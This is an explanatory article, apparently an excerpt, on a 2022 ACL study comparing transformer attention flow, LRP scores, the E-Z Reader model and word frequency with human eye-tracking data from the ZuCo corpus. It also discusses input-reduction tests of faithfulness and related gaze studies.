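# Do transformers attend to the words people look at? The 2022 gaze study by Eberle, Brandl, Pilot and Søgaard

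## Measuring where people look and what a transformer attends to

When people read, their eyes rest on some words and skip others. Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, also treat words unequally. At every stage of processing, they compute attention weights, numbers that set how much one word draws on another. Researchers can therefore get two numbers for each word in a sentence, one from an eye tracker and one from a transformer, and check whether the same words score high on both.

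In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (2022), Oliver Eberle, Stephanie Brandl, Jonas Pilot and Anders Søgaard made that check for people reading with a task in mind, such as finding out whether a sentence mentions an award. Eberle and Brandl are equal first authors, and the four worked at the Technische Universität Berlin and the University of Copenhagen. They presented the work at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Dublin in May 2022. Researchers already knew that attention weights often correlate with gaze. Eberle and colleagues asked whether large pretrained models predict task-driven gaze as well as a classical psychological model of reading does, and whether training a transformer on a task makes its attention more like the gaze of people doing that task.

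A close match between attention and gaze would be welcome to people who use attention weights to explain a model's answer, a common but disputed practice. Its value would depend on the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged the field to make in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people or agrees with what they find important, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlighting would help users make better decisions, although it has no connection with how the model works.

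Agreement with gaze is only a loose measure of plausibility, because nobody asked the readers which words mattered to them. Readers may look longer at a word because it is important, but also because it is long or rare. Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to be free of human judgement, and Eberle and colleagues ran a separate test, input reduction, on the models themselves. Such tests are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still treats faithfulness as an open problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. They rely on proxies, which can give different results for different tasks and models.

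### The readers and their texts

The gaze data come from the Zurich Cognitive Language Processing Corpus (ZuCo). Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues (2018) recorded twelve native English speakers, aged 22 to 54, for *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading*. Each person read three sets of sentences over four to six hours. Each sentence stayed whole on the screen until the reader pressed a button, so people could linger, skip and go back as they liked.

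| | Film reviews | Wikipedia, natural reading | Wikipedia, relation search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 400 | 300 | 407 |
| Average length | 17.7 words | 21.3 words | 20.1 words |
| Question to the reader | Rate the film (47 sentences) | Question on content (68 sentences) | Does the relation occur? (every sentence) |
| Correct answers | 80% | 88% | 93% |
| Average time per sentence | 5.5 seconds | 7.2 seconds | 4.2 seconds |

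Eberle and colleagues used two reading tasks, the film reviews and the relation search. In the relation search, sentences came in blocks, one for each of nine relations such as employer, nationality or award, so readers knew beforehand what to look for. After every sentence, they answered yes or no to whether it contained the relation, and 72 of the 407 sentences did not.

The film reviews provide rather little evidence about how a task affects eye movements. Hollenstein and colleagues list them under "normal reading". The instructions simply asked people to read, and a request to rate the film followed only about one sentence in eight. Dividing the average time by the average length gives roughly 0.34 seconds per word for natural reading, 0.31 for the film reviews and 0.21 for the relation search. The texts differ, so the film-review figure is only a rough guide, but it is much closer to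 natural reading than to the search.

The 48 Wikipedia sentences that appear in both the natural reading and the relation search allow a cleaner comparison, because any difference in gaze cannot come from the wording. It could still come from familiarity, since all twelve people did the natural reading in their first session and the search in their second.

A camera recorded the position of the eye 500 times a second. Software then divided the recording into fixations, in which the eye stays nearly still and takes in text, and saccades, the jumps between them. According to *EMTeC*, a 2025 corpus of eye movements on machine-written texts, an average fixation in reading lasts about 200 to 250 milliseconds and a saccade 20 to 80. Hollenstein and colleagues assigned each fixation to the word whose area on the screen contained it and discarded fixations shorter than 100 milliseconds as unlikely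 to reflect reading. They then added up the durations of the remaining fixations on each word, including later returns to it, to get its total fixation time. Eberle and colleagues averaged this time over the readers to get one human score per word.

Other researchers might have made different choices at each step. In *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading*, a survey of such datasets, Jakobi, Reich and colleagues (2026) warn that the detection algorithm and its thresholds can greatly shift the start and end of a fixation. Total fixation time includes rereading, unlike the length of the first fixation, which ZuCo also supplies. A reader with a task may well go back to the word that settles the question, but a reader who has misunderstood the sentence goes back as well. Twelve people is also a small group for a claim about readers in general. Hollenstein and colleagues chose to record many sentences instead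 of many people, and they advise testing any hypothesis drawn from the data on a larger group.

### Attention weights, and how to trace them back to words

A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. It then revises the vectors layer by layer. Within a layer, the network computes three further vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. To revise token i, it multiplies the query of i with the key of every token j, and rescales the results so that they are positive and add up to 1:

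weight of i on j = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens m that i can attend to. The attention step then outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. One of the ZuCo film reviews reads "The film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry". If "poetry" had a weight of .6 on "mesmerizing" in some layer, the value vector of "mesmerizing" would make up 60 per cent of the average for "poetry". Each layer has several heads that do this in parallel, each with its own weights.

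Eberle and colleagues took attention weights from three model families widely used at the time. BERT, from 2018, learned from ordinary text by filling in hidden words. RoBERTa has the same basic design but was trained longer and on more text. T5 treats every task as turning one text into another. The team compared base and large versions of BERT, and also fine-tuned BERT by training it further on sentiment classification and relation extraction. If a task shapes the model's attention as it shapes people's gaze, the fine-tuned version should better match people reading for that task.

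The simplest word score is raw attention, the weights of the last layer averaged over its heads. It takes almost no extra computation, and plots of raw weights were the usual way to look inside a transformer. But by the last layer, each vector mixes information from many positions, so a high weight on position 5 doesn't necessarily mean that the fifth word mattered.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested how well raw attention reflects each word's effect on a model's prediction. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out one word at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. The rank correlation between raw attention and these changes (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation) was .69 in the first layer and .29 in the last.

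Their remedy, attention flow, treats the network as a system of pipes. Each attention weight is the capacity of a pipe between a position in one layer and a position in the layer below. A single route can carry only as much water as its narrowest pipe. A word's score is the most water that can flow from an output position down to that word without exceeding any pipe's capacity.

A toy network with two words and two layers is enough to see the effect. The output position has a weight of .7 on middle node 1 and .3 on middle node 2. Node 1 has .2 on word 1 and .8 on word 2. Node 2 has .9 on word 1 and .1 on word 2. Two routes lead to each word, one through each node:

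Flow to word 1 = min(.7, .2) + min(.3, .9) = .2 + .3 = .5

Flow to word 2 = min(.7, .8) + min(.3, .1) = .7 + .1 = .8

The top layer alone, with weights of .7 and .3, would suggest that position 1 is more important. Attention flow gives word 2 the higher score because node 1 gets most of its input from that word. The two scores add up to 1.3 because each word's flow is calculated separately, with the full capacity of every connection available each time. The scores therefore rank the words but are not shares of a whole.

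In the toy network, the two routes to a word share no pipes, so adding the capacities of their narrowest pipes gives the maximum flow. In a deeper network, routes share pipes, so a maximum-flow algorithm has to find the best way to distribute the flow. The computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a sentence twice as long takes about sixteen times as much. The toy network also leaves out the residual connection, which adds each position's old vector to the output of the attention step. Abnar and Zuidema account for this by halving all the attention weights and giving the other half of the capacity to the pipe that runs straight down from each position to itself.

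On the verb task, attention flow from the last layer had a rank correlation of .70 with the blanking test, compared with .29 for raw attention. This result is a good reason to prefer attention flow, but it comes from one small model on a task where a single word usually decides the answer. Abnar and Zuidema also tested a compressed version of BERT, fine-tuned on film-review sentiment, and compared the scores with the model's gradients, which measure how much its output responds to small changes in each input. The correlations were only .14 for attention flow and .09 for raw attention. This second model is much more like the ones in the gaze study, and neither score is a good guide to which words influenced its output. Attention flow could therefore match gaze well without being a good account of the model.

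### Scores that do not come from attention weights

Eberle and colleagues trained two small networks from scratch on the two tasks to see what a model learns from the task alone. One was a convolutional network, which processes short runs of neighbouring words, and the other had a single self-attention layer. A convolutional network has no attention weights, so the team scored the words for both networks with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

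LRP starts from the model's output score for a class, such as "positive review", and divides it among the words. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) sets out the procedure for text: represent the words as vectors, run the network forwards to its output, pass the output back through the layers, and add up what arrives at each word. On the way back, every neuron distributes its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

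relevance passed from j to i = (contribution of i to j / sum of all contributions to j) × relevance of j

If a neuron has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, the first input receives a relevance of 3 and the second −1, which still add up to 2. When a network keeps only the largest of several values, as convolutional networks for text do, that value receives all the relevance.

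Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, were the first to use LRP on text, with a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. When they deleted the words with the highest relevance, accuracy fell faster than when they picked the words by a gradient method or at random. The evidence that LRP is faithful for this kind of network is therefore better than the evidence that attention flow is faithful for BERT. LRP scores can also be positive or negative, depending on whether a word counts for or against a class. Gaze time doesn't show this difference, because a reader may look just as long at a negative word in a favourable review as at a positive one.

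The transformers' psychological competitor is E-Z Reader, a rule-based model of how the eyes move in reading. In this model, as Reichle, Pollatsek and Rayner (2012) explain in *Using E-Z Reader to Simulate Eye Movements in Nonreading Tasks*, readers attend to one word at a time and identify it in two stages. The first is a familiarity check, a quick sense that recognition is about to succeed. Once it is complete, the reader starts preparing the next eye movement. The second stage, lexical access, retrieves the word's meaning, and attention then moves to the next word. If a word is then hard to fit into the sentence, the eyes go back.

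How long the familiarity check takes depends on how common a word is and how well the context predicts it. With the default values from 2012, and unless the reader has already guessed the word, the average time in milliseconds is

104 − 3.5 × ln(occurrences per million words) − 39 × predictability

where predictability is the share of people who guess the word from the text before it. A word that occurs once in a million and that nobody would guess takes 104 milliseconds, and an equally unexpected word that occurs a thousand times in a million takes about 80. Length comes in through eyesight, because letters far from the point of fixation are harder to make out. With the eye on the middle letter, the 104 milliseconds become about 114 for a word of three letters and 142 for one of nine.

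None of these rules refers to a task. Eberle and colleagues ran version 10.2 of the E-Z Reader on the ZuCo sentences, and its predictions show how much of the gaze record ordinary reading can explain. If a transformer matches the gaze of people reading for a task no better than the E-Z Reader does, the match is not evidence that the transformer's attention reflects what those people find relevant. The E-Z Reader is one of several theories. *Eyettention II*, a 2026 paper on a neural model of eye movements, describes both it and SWIFT, in which readers process several words at once.

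Word frequency is the simplest score in the study. Eberle and colleagues took each word's probability in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, and inverted it so that rare words score high. Readers look longer at rare words whatever they are reading for, and the score requires only a dictionary lookup, so any more elaborate model should beat it.

### Choices that can tilt the comparison

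Gaze data have one number per word, but transformers often split a rare word into several tokens. Eberle and colleagues gave such a word the highest score among its tokens. This can make transformers appear to match human gaze more closely than they do, because a word split into four tokens has four chances of a high score, and the split words are mostly the long, rare ones that people look at longest. Averaging the tokens' scores would not have had this effect.

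The team also dropped the first and last tokens. Transformers tend to put a lot of attention on the boundaries of their input, and readers' eye movements are unusual there too, because their eyes are coming from the previous screen or moving to the button. Excluding these tokens makes the comparison cleaner, but leaves out how gaze and attention compare at the start and end of a sentence.

LRP comes in several variants, with different rules for dividing relevance in different layers. For the convolutional network, Eberle and colleagues picked the settings whose scores correlated best with gaze. They tuned no other model's scoring method to the human data, so the convolutional network had an advantage. Its scores still matched gaze far less well than the transformers' attention flow, and without the tuning the gap would have been at least as wide.

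It is harder to draw conclusions about the models from this gap, because Eberle and colleagues scored the transformers by attention weights and the small networks by LRP. Attention flow spreads its scores over many words, while LRP on a network trained for one task can put nearly all of the score on a few. People look at most of the longer words in a sentence, so a score that spreads out has an advantage in matching their gaze, whichever model it comes from.

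## How closely the model scores match reading times

Eberle and colleagues compared word scores with reading times by Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. Suppose a reader's eyes rest on five words for 80, 210, 60, 340 and 260 milliseconds, and a model gives the same words scores of .10, .20, .15, .25 and .30. The ranks, from lowest to highest, are:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 |
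|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by fixation time | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Rank by model score | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, and with n = 5 words the correlation is

1 − 6 × 4 / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings −1, and unrelated rankings 0 on average. Only the order counts, so the result would still be 0.8 if readers had looked at the fourth word ten times as long. This suits a comparison between milliseconds and attention weights, which have no common unit. It also explains why scores that concentrate on a few words tend to match gaze badly, since the tiny scores of the other words decide nearly all the ranks.

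Researchers can calculate a correlation for a whole corpus by averaging the correlations within each sentence or by pooling all the words. Pooling mixes in differences between sentences. Raw attention weights add up to 1 in every sentence, so the average word gets .10 in a sentence of ten words and .025 in one of forty, even if people read both at the same pace. The choice can change the result a lot. Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021), in *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing*, found that word length and reading time in ZuCo correlated at .75 within sentences but .47 over all words, even after they adjusted for sentence length. The correlations below are averages over sentences unless the text says otherwise.

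### Attention flow against the E-Z Reader and word frequency

| Word score | Film reviews | Relation search |
|---|---|---|
| E-Z Reader | .67 | .56 |
| Word frequency (rare words high) | .64 | .46 |
| BERT-base, attention flow | .63 | .61 |
| "Self-attention", without LRP | .54 | .61 |
| T5, attention flow | .53 | .46 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | .52 | .46 |
| Convolutional network, LRP | .26 | .18 |
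| BERT, raw attention | .11 | .09 |

Tracing BERT's attention weights back through all the layers gives word scores that match gaze fairly closely, which puts BERT near the top of the table. Averaging the last layer's weights gives almost no match and puts it at the bottom. Whether BERT "attends to" the words people look at therefore depends on how the word scores are calculated.

On the film reviews, no transformer matched reading times better than the E-Z Reader or even word frequency. In the relation search, BERT's attention flow did better than both, while T5 and RoBERTa only equalled word frequency. BERT received only the sentence, with no indication of whether readers were looking for an award or an employer. Its lead must therefore come from features that draw readers' eyes whatever relation they are searching for, perhaps the names and dates that many relations involve.

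The row labelled "self-attention" does not fit the paper's summary, which says the shallow models trail the transformers. Eberle and colleagues do not define the row, but it most likely contains the attention weights of the small one-layer network, used directly without LRP. If so, a network trained from scratch matched the searching readers exactly as well as BERT did, and the shallow models' poor results elsewhere in the table are due more to LRP than to the networks.

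All these figures refer to an average reader. Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, used the same ZuCo tasks but scored words by gradient saliency, which is based on the size of the model's gradients. On the film reviews, the scores from a fine-tuned BERT-base had a correlation of .61 with the readers' averaged times, but only .28 to .51 with the times of individual readers. Averaging removes personal habits and chance, so averaged times are easier to predict. The match was no closer for readers who did better at the task.

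### Where the match breaks down

Attention flow matches gaze less well on words that are hard to predict from context. The match is also weaker within some word classes. In the film reviews, Eberle and colleagues found correlations of only .16 for nouns and verbs and .12 for proper nouns.

These figures are compatible with an overall correlation of .63 because much of the overall match comes from the easy distinction between function words and content words. People spend little time on words like "the" and "of" and more on content words, and Hollenstein and Beinborn found the same division in BERT's saliency scores. Take the review "The film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry", and suppose people look least at "the" and "a". A score that ranks those two words equal last and all the others equal first would have a correlation of .79 with gaze, however the other five rank in reading time.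 Correlations within a single word class don't benefit from this distinction. A single review also has only a few nouns, so the figures by class probably pool words from many sentences, which tends to lower correlations.

Attention flow is a weak guide to which of two content words readers look at longer, such as "poetry" or "film" in a film review. Anyone hoping to use attention as a stand-in for human judgement needs this distinction, because it reveals more about how people read the review than the familiar finding that they look longer at "poetry" than at "a".

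### How much word length and frequency explain

On the film reviews, word frequency alone matched gaze as well as BERT's attention flow did. The two scores could still capture different aspects of gaze, so the useful test is whether adding attention flow improves a prediction of gaze that already includes simple word properties such as frequency.

Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, ran this test on eye-tracking data in English, Dutch, German and Russian. Their best BERT scores had correlations with gaze of about .5 or more in every language, and .8 in German. They then fitted regressions that predict reading time from different combinations of scores, pooling all the words of a corpus. The figures below are R², the share of the variation in reading time that a regression accounts for:

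| | English (ZuCo) | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length in words | 1–68 | 5–13 |
| Frequency and word length | .30 | .49 |
| Attention flow alone | .40 | .09 |
| Last-layer attention alone | .39 | .09 |
| Frequency, word length and attention flow | .60 | .51 |

In English, attention flow appears to double the variance that word frequency and length explain. But last-layer attention does just as well on its own, although its rank correlation with gaze is weak. Sentence length probably explains this. Morger and colleagues scaled the reading times to add up to 1 in each sentence, which makes each word's share smaller in a long sentence. Any score that also shrinks in long sentences will then predict the shares, even if it ranks the words within a sentence badly. The Russian sentences are all short, so sentence length can have little effect there, and attention flow raises R² only from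 .49 to .51. This explanation is an inference from their figures. Morger and colleagues themselves suggest that attention has a more linear relation to gaze than saliency does.

Word length is an even stronger baseline than frequency. In ZuCo, Hollenstein and Beinborn found that gaze correlated at .75 with the number of letters and at .68 with BERT's saliency. For readers of an Agatha Christie novel, the figures were .69 and .54. In the German data of Morger and colleagues, length reached .85, also higher than any BERT score.

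A transformer has no direct information about the number of letters in a word, but splitting words into tokens favours long ones, especially if researchers add up the token weights instead of taking the highest. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, point out that when the weights are added up, long words score high even if the model spreads its attention evenly. Untrained networks show roughly how much of a match can come from such causes. In the study by Wu and colleagues, who added up the token scores, BERT-base with random weights still had a correlation of .24 with gaze on the film reviews. In the relation search the correlation was only .08, so training accounts for most of the match there.

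### Whether the reader's task makes a difference

The 48 Wikipedia sentences that people read both naturally and while searching for a relation offer the most direct test of whether attention follows the task. BERT's attention flow had a correlation of .69 with natural reading and .62 with the relation search, which goes against the idea that attention resembles task-driven gaze in particular. But the difference is small and based on few sentences, and people generally read much faster during the search. Faster reading leaves fewer fixations per word, which makes the human ranking noisier and could lower the correlation for any model score.

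Eberle and colleagues also found that fine-tuning BERT barely changed the correlations. They conclude that training a transformer on a task does not bring it closer to how people read for that task.

The fine-tuning in the 2022 study may have changed BERT's attention too little to show an effect. The team trained BERT-base on sentiment with a learning rate of 1e-6. The learning rate determines how far each training step moves a network's weights. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model at 2e-5, twenty times as high, and the match between its saliency scores and gaze rose from .55 to .61 on the film reviews and from .51 to .53 in the relation search. Attributing the 2022 result to the low learning rate is an inference, because the number of training steps also matters and no one has repeated the attention-flow comparison at the higher rate.

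The gains that Wu and colleagues report may also have another explanation. Their saliency scores depend on the model's output for the right class, which meant little before fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned to classify anything. Fine-tuning may have improved the scores by making that output meaningful, without changing which words the rest of the network relies on. Not every model improved, either. BERT-large fell from .59 to .57 on the film reviews, and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, fell from .49 to .45 in the relation search.

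Zou and colleagues found a clearer effect of the task in an experiment with longer texts. Their readers saw a question, then a passage of 117 to 456 words, then four possible answers. The questions came from English exams for Chinese high schools, and matching words between passage and answer barely helped to solve them. Some questions were about a detail, others about the passage as a whole. In the main experiment, 25 Chinese students read the passages for each type of question, and they were paid less the longer they took.

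Zou and colleagues gave BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, the same passages together with the question and a possible answer. These models score an answer using the final vector of a special marker at the start of the input. For every word, the team recorded the attention weight from this marker to the word in each of the 12 heads of each of the 12 layers, giving 144 weights per word. They fitted a regression that predicts reading time from these weights and tested it on data left out of the fitting. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual times, which uses the values rather than their ranks, was about .3 for untrained networks and .5 for pretrained ones. Fine-tuning on the exam questions raised it further for questions about details, but not for questions about the whole passage.

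A different group of people had marked the words that mattered for each question. Readers spent longer on those words, even after the team controlled for word length, frequency, predictability and position on the screen. Attention in the models' deep layers was sensitive to the marked words only after fine-tuning. Another twenty people read 96 of the passages without knowing the question. Their reading times showed no effect of the marked words, and the fine-tuned models predicted those times no better than the pretrained models did.

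Several differences in design can explain why fine-tuning helped here and not in the 2022 study:

- The models of Zou and colleagues had the question in their input, as the readers had it in mind. BERT in the relation search had only the sentence.
- Most lines of a long passage are irrelevant to a given question, so a reader with a goal can save a lot of time. A sentence of twenty words leaves much less to skip.
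- The regression could give more weight to whichever heads resembled gaze. With a plain average of all 144 weights, the correlation for the fine-tuned models was only .3. Eberle and colleagues fitted nothing to the reading times when they calculated attention flow.
- Most of the readers were not native speakers of English. With native speakers, like those in ZuCo, fine-tuned models had only a slight advantage over pretrained ones.

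The two results are therefore compatible. Fine-tuning can put information about the reader's goal into some attention weights, where a regression can find it, without making a transformer's attention as a whole resemble the gaze of someone doing the task. Zou and colleagues also suggest that studies of the last layer disagree because fine-tuning adapts that layer to the task, while the task only weakly affects native speakers' reading times.

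### Earlier and later comparisons

In 2020, Ekta Sood and colleagues compared gaze with attention in networks that answer questions about documents. According to Wu and colleagues, Sood's team took each word's highest token weight in the last layer and found that transformer attention differed markedly from gaze. A year later, Hollenstein and Beinborn also found a weak match in the last layer. BERT's averaged attention weights there had a correlation of .11 with gaze in ZuCo, the same figure that Eberle and colleagues later found on the film reviews. To measure saliency, Hollenstein and Beinborn hid each word in turn, had BERT guess it, and added up how strongly the guesses depended on each of the other words. Saliency had a correlation of .68 with gaze, slightly lower than that of word length.

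Attention can match reading times as well as saliency does if it is taken from the right layer. *Eye Gaze and Self-attention* (2022) reports strong correlations between reading times and attention in the early layers of pretrained transformers, regardless of model size. Morger and colleagues found that first-layer attention usually matched gaze about as well as attention flow, with much less computation. In the first layer, each vector still mostly represents a single word, so the attention weights can reflect simple properties such as how common that word is. The high correlations of attention flow may likewise come more from information about single words than from what the deeper layers compute about the sentence.

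A model that matches gaze more closely is not necessarily more accurate. Of the fine-tuned models that Wu and colleagues tested on the film reviews, RoBERTa classified the most sentences correctly, 83 per cent against 75 for BERT-base, but its correlation with gaze was lower, at .47 against .61.

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, extended the comparison to chatbots. They tracked the eyes of 24 people who read two answers to a prompt and chose the better one. The models they tested included BERT and RoBERTa, which are encoders and use the words both before and after each position. They also tested Llama and Mistral models from 2023 and 2024, which are decoders and produce text from left to right, using only the words that came before. For each model, they used the layer that matched gaze best.

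The encoders matched gaze better than the decoders, although the encoders are older and much smaller. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest that using context in both directions is closer to how people read, since readers look back. The scoring method may also have contributed, because the team scored each word by the attention it received from the rest of the answer. In a decoder, the first word can receive attention from every later word, but the last word can receive it only from itself, so position alone can raise the scores of early words. Hollenstein and Beinborn had expected a similar distortion if anyone applied their saliency method to left-to-right models.

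Training on human preferences did not reliably improve the match with gaze. The plain version of Llama 3.1 generally matched gaze better than both the version tuned to follow instructions and a reward model built on it. Reward models are trained to predict which answer people will prefer. They matched gaze more closely when they received the prompt along with the answer, and the readers had also seen the prompt first.

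## Whether the words people look at are the words the model uses

BERT's attention flow ranks words roughly by how long readers look at them, but this does not show that BERT's answer depends on those words. Eberle and colleagues therefore tested this on fine-tuned BERT models. They fed in the words of each sentence in an order set by a score and measured how soon the model predicted the right label.

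### Revealing a sentence word by word

This test, input reduction, follows a method that Shi Feng and colleagues published in 2018. It starts with every word hidden, then reveals the words one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. After each step, the team recorded the probability that BERT gave to the true label. The area under the resulting curve, in effect the average probability over all the steps, measures how good the order is.

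Take the favourable review "The film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry" and two possible orders. The probabilities here are invented:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A | mesmerizing | poetry | achieves | film | often | a | the |
| Probability of "positive" | .90 | .92 | .94 | .95 | .95 | .96 | .96 |
| Order B | film | poetry | achieves | mesmerizing | often | a | the |
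| Probability of "positive" | .40 | .55 | .60 | .95 | .95 | .96 | .96 |

From the fourth step on, BERT has the same words in both cases and gives the same answer. Order A averages higher, .94 against .77, because the decisive word comes first.

In both tasks, the LRP scores of the two small networks gave the best orders, beating attention flow from every transformer. In the relation search, human gaze came next. In the film reviews, gaze did only as well as the E-Z Reader, which doesn't account for the reader's task. The flows from BERT, RoBERTa and T5 performed about equally well. Ordering words by frequency did worse than ordering them at random.

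The frequency result is weaker evidence against word frequency than it seems. In input reduction, Eberle and colleagues put common words first, the reverse of the order they used in the comparison with gaze, so BERT received words like "the" and "of" before anything informative. They don't discuss any result for putting rare words first. If putting common words first does worse than chance, the opposite order would probably do better than chance, and simply looking up word frequencies might have come close to gaze here too.

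The types of words that came first help to explain the other results. In the film reviews, the convolutional network's scores tended to put adjectives first, while most of the other scores put nouns first. An adjective like "mesmerizing" often determines the sentiment, and a noun like "film" rarely does. In the relation search, proper nouns usually came first, but less often for the E-Z Reader, which also overrated punctuation. Gaze may have beaten the E-Z Reader on relations simply because people spend more time on names than on punctuation. A better comparison would be gaze from people reading the same sentences without a task, since they may also linger on names.

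### Sparse scores and spread-out scores

Eberle and colleagues suggest that the small networks did well because their scores are sparse, meaning that a few words hold most of the total. They measured this with entropy. If pᵢ is the share of a sentence's total score that belongs to word i, then

entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Four words with equal shares have an entropy of 2 bits. If the shares are .7, .1, .1 and .1, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally weighted words that would have the same entropy, which is about 2.6 for the unequal shares.

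| Word score | Film reviews (bits) | Relation search (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Human gaze | 3.44 | 3.38 |
| E-Z Reader | 3.44 | 3.46 |
| BERT, attention flow | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 3.61 | 3.60 |
| T5, attention flow | 3.61 | 3.63 |
| Convolutional network, LRP | 2.93 | 2.98 |
| Small self-attention network, LRP | 2.16 | 1.81 |
| BERT, raw attention | 2.37 | 2.48 |
| Highest possible value | 4.09 | 4.09 |

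The highest possible value corresponds to about 17 equally weighted words. By the same conversion, gaze in the relation search spreads over about 10 words, BERT's attention flow over 12, and the small self-attention network's LRP scores over three or four.

Eberle and colleagues conclude from these figures and the input reduction that sparser scores are more faithful. On their conference poster, they describe a trade-off between sparsity, faithfulness and correlation with gaze. BERT reaches the right answer faster with sparse scores than with spread-out ones, but sparse scores match gaze less well.

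Sparsity itself can't explain the difference, because input reduction uses only the ranking of the words. Suppose four words have shares of .4, .3, .2 and .1. Squaring the shares and rescaling them to add up to 1 lowers the entropy from 1.85 to 1.56 bits, but the ranking and the test result stay the same. Low entropy can at most be a sign that a network has singled out the decisive words.

The small networks also differ from the transformers in two other ways. They learned only from the task, starting from ready-made word vectors, and their scores come from LRP instead of attention. Eberle and colleagues mention the training as a possible reason for the difference in spread. Separating the three factors would require LRP scores from BERT or the small self-attention network's attention weights.

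Raw attention would have been another useful test of whether sparse scores are generally more faithful. At 2.3 to 2.7 bits in all three transformers, it is sparser than the convolutional network's scores, so it should do well in input reduction if the pattern is general. Abnar and Zuidema's experiments suggest it would not, because they found that raw attention to a word was only weakly related to the word's effect. Eberle and colleagues discuss no input-reduction result for raw attention.

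The other half of the trade-off, that sparser scores match gaze less well, also holds only loosely. The small self-attention network had the sparsest scores in the table, but its LRP scores correlated with gaze at .43 on the film reviews and .36 in the relation search. The convolutional network's scores were more spread out but matched gaze less well.

### Words that suffice for BERT

The word scores that did best came from networks other than the BERT being tested. In relation extraction, the small self-attention network classified 67.5 per cent of the sentences correctly and BERT-base 78.3 per cent, yet the small network's scores gave one of the best word rankings for BERT. Those scores cannot faithfully describe how BERT processes a sentence, because they were computed without BERT. They show that the two networks can reach the right label from similar words.

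Input reduction thus tests which words suffice. If a review contains both "mesmerizing" and "brilliant", one of them may be enough, but BERT might rely mostly on the other when it has the whole sentence. BERT also learned the task from complete sentences, so its behaviour on two or three isolated words may not be typical.

The comparison between the transformers is more informative about faithfulness. If attention flow showed how a particular model makes its decisions, BERT's flow should guide BERT better than the flows of RoBERTa and T5. The three flows performed about equally well, which suggests attention flow mostly captures properties of the sentence that any of these models would pick up.

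In computer vision, too, *Human Gaze Improves Vision Transformers by Token Masking* (2025) reports that transformers can classify images from the regions people look at, in some configurations more accurately than from the whole image. They did this even though their attention had a clearly different structure from human gaze.

### Whether people read inefficiently

Compared with the small networks, people spread their gaze widely even when they are searching for a relation. Eberle and colleagues call this strategy suboptimal for the task and attribute it to the strong influence of natural reading. On the 48 sentences that people read both ways, gaze during the search correlated at .72 with gaze during natural reading, higher than with any model.

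That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well two natural readings of the same sentences would agree. The task would have changed how people read very little if those readings correlated at .75, but a good deal if they correlated at .95.

The entropy values also make individual readers look less selective than they are, because the team averaged gaze over twelve people. Averaged gaze can have a higher entropy than the readers have on average, but never a lower one. For example, if one reader looks only at the first word and another only at the second, each has an entropy of 0, but their averaged gaze has an entropy of 1 bit.

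Readers have to look at or near a word to find out whether it matters, whereas LRP assigns its scores after the network has processed the whole sentence. Some of the time people spend on irrelevant words therefore goes to finding the relevant ones. A fairer comparison would use only the fixations after a reader has found the evidence, or a model that is penalized for each word it receives.

### Gaze as a yardstick for explanations

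In their discussion, Eberle and colleagues call gaze a promising way to evaluate the faithfulness of machine learning models. But agreement with people bears only on whether an explanation is plausible, and the study's own results are a reason for caution. BERT's attention flow matches gaze far better than the convolutional network's LRP scores do, but the LRP scores do better on input reduction.

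An earlier experiment shows how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a recurrent network with an attention step to recognise what one person or thing in a sentence feels about, or does to, another. They then added a training penalty for attention weights that departed from rationales, the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. This raised the network's task scores by about 5 to 8 points.

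To measure faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn and noted which one lowered the network's confidence most. They counted how many words a person would have to check, starting with the highest attention weight, to find that word. One of their two corpora records whether one thing is good or bad for another, as in "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", where the marked word is "hurt". On this corpus, training with rationales cut the count from about 8.5 to 2 for sentences the network classified correctly.

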